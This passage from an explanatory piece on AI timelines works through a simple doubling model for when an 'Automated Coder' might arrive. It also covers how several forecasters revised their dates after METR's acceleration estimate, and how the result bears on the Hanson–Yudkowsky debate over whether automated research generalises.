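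*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple model for the first milestone. It takes the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated in August 2026 that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20:

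doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 4.25

time needed = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the wait would be only 15 months. The staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but this affects the doubling time only if their bias changes over time.

Such forecasts can move quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's whole research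 staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published in a hurry.

Hanson's objection applies to the further step from automated research to general AI. Faster research helps most where a computer can run the experiment and check the result. Lifland himself expects a shortage of good data to slow progress somewhat where models can't produce their own reliable data, and another of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, allows for unknown bottlenecks that no amount of automated coding would remove. Yudkowsky's side of the argument will look much stronger if automated researchers soon produce models that can also settle disputes between neighbours or manage a building site, and Hanson's will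 look much stronger if they mostly produce better programmers and mathematicians.
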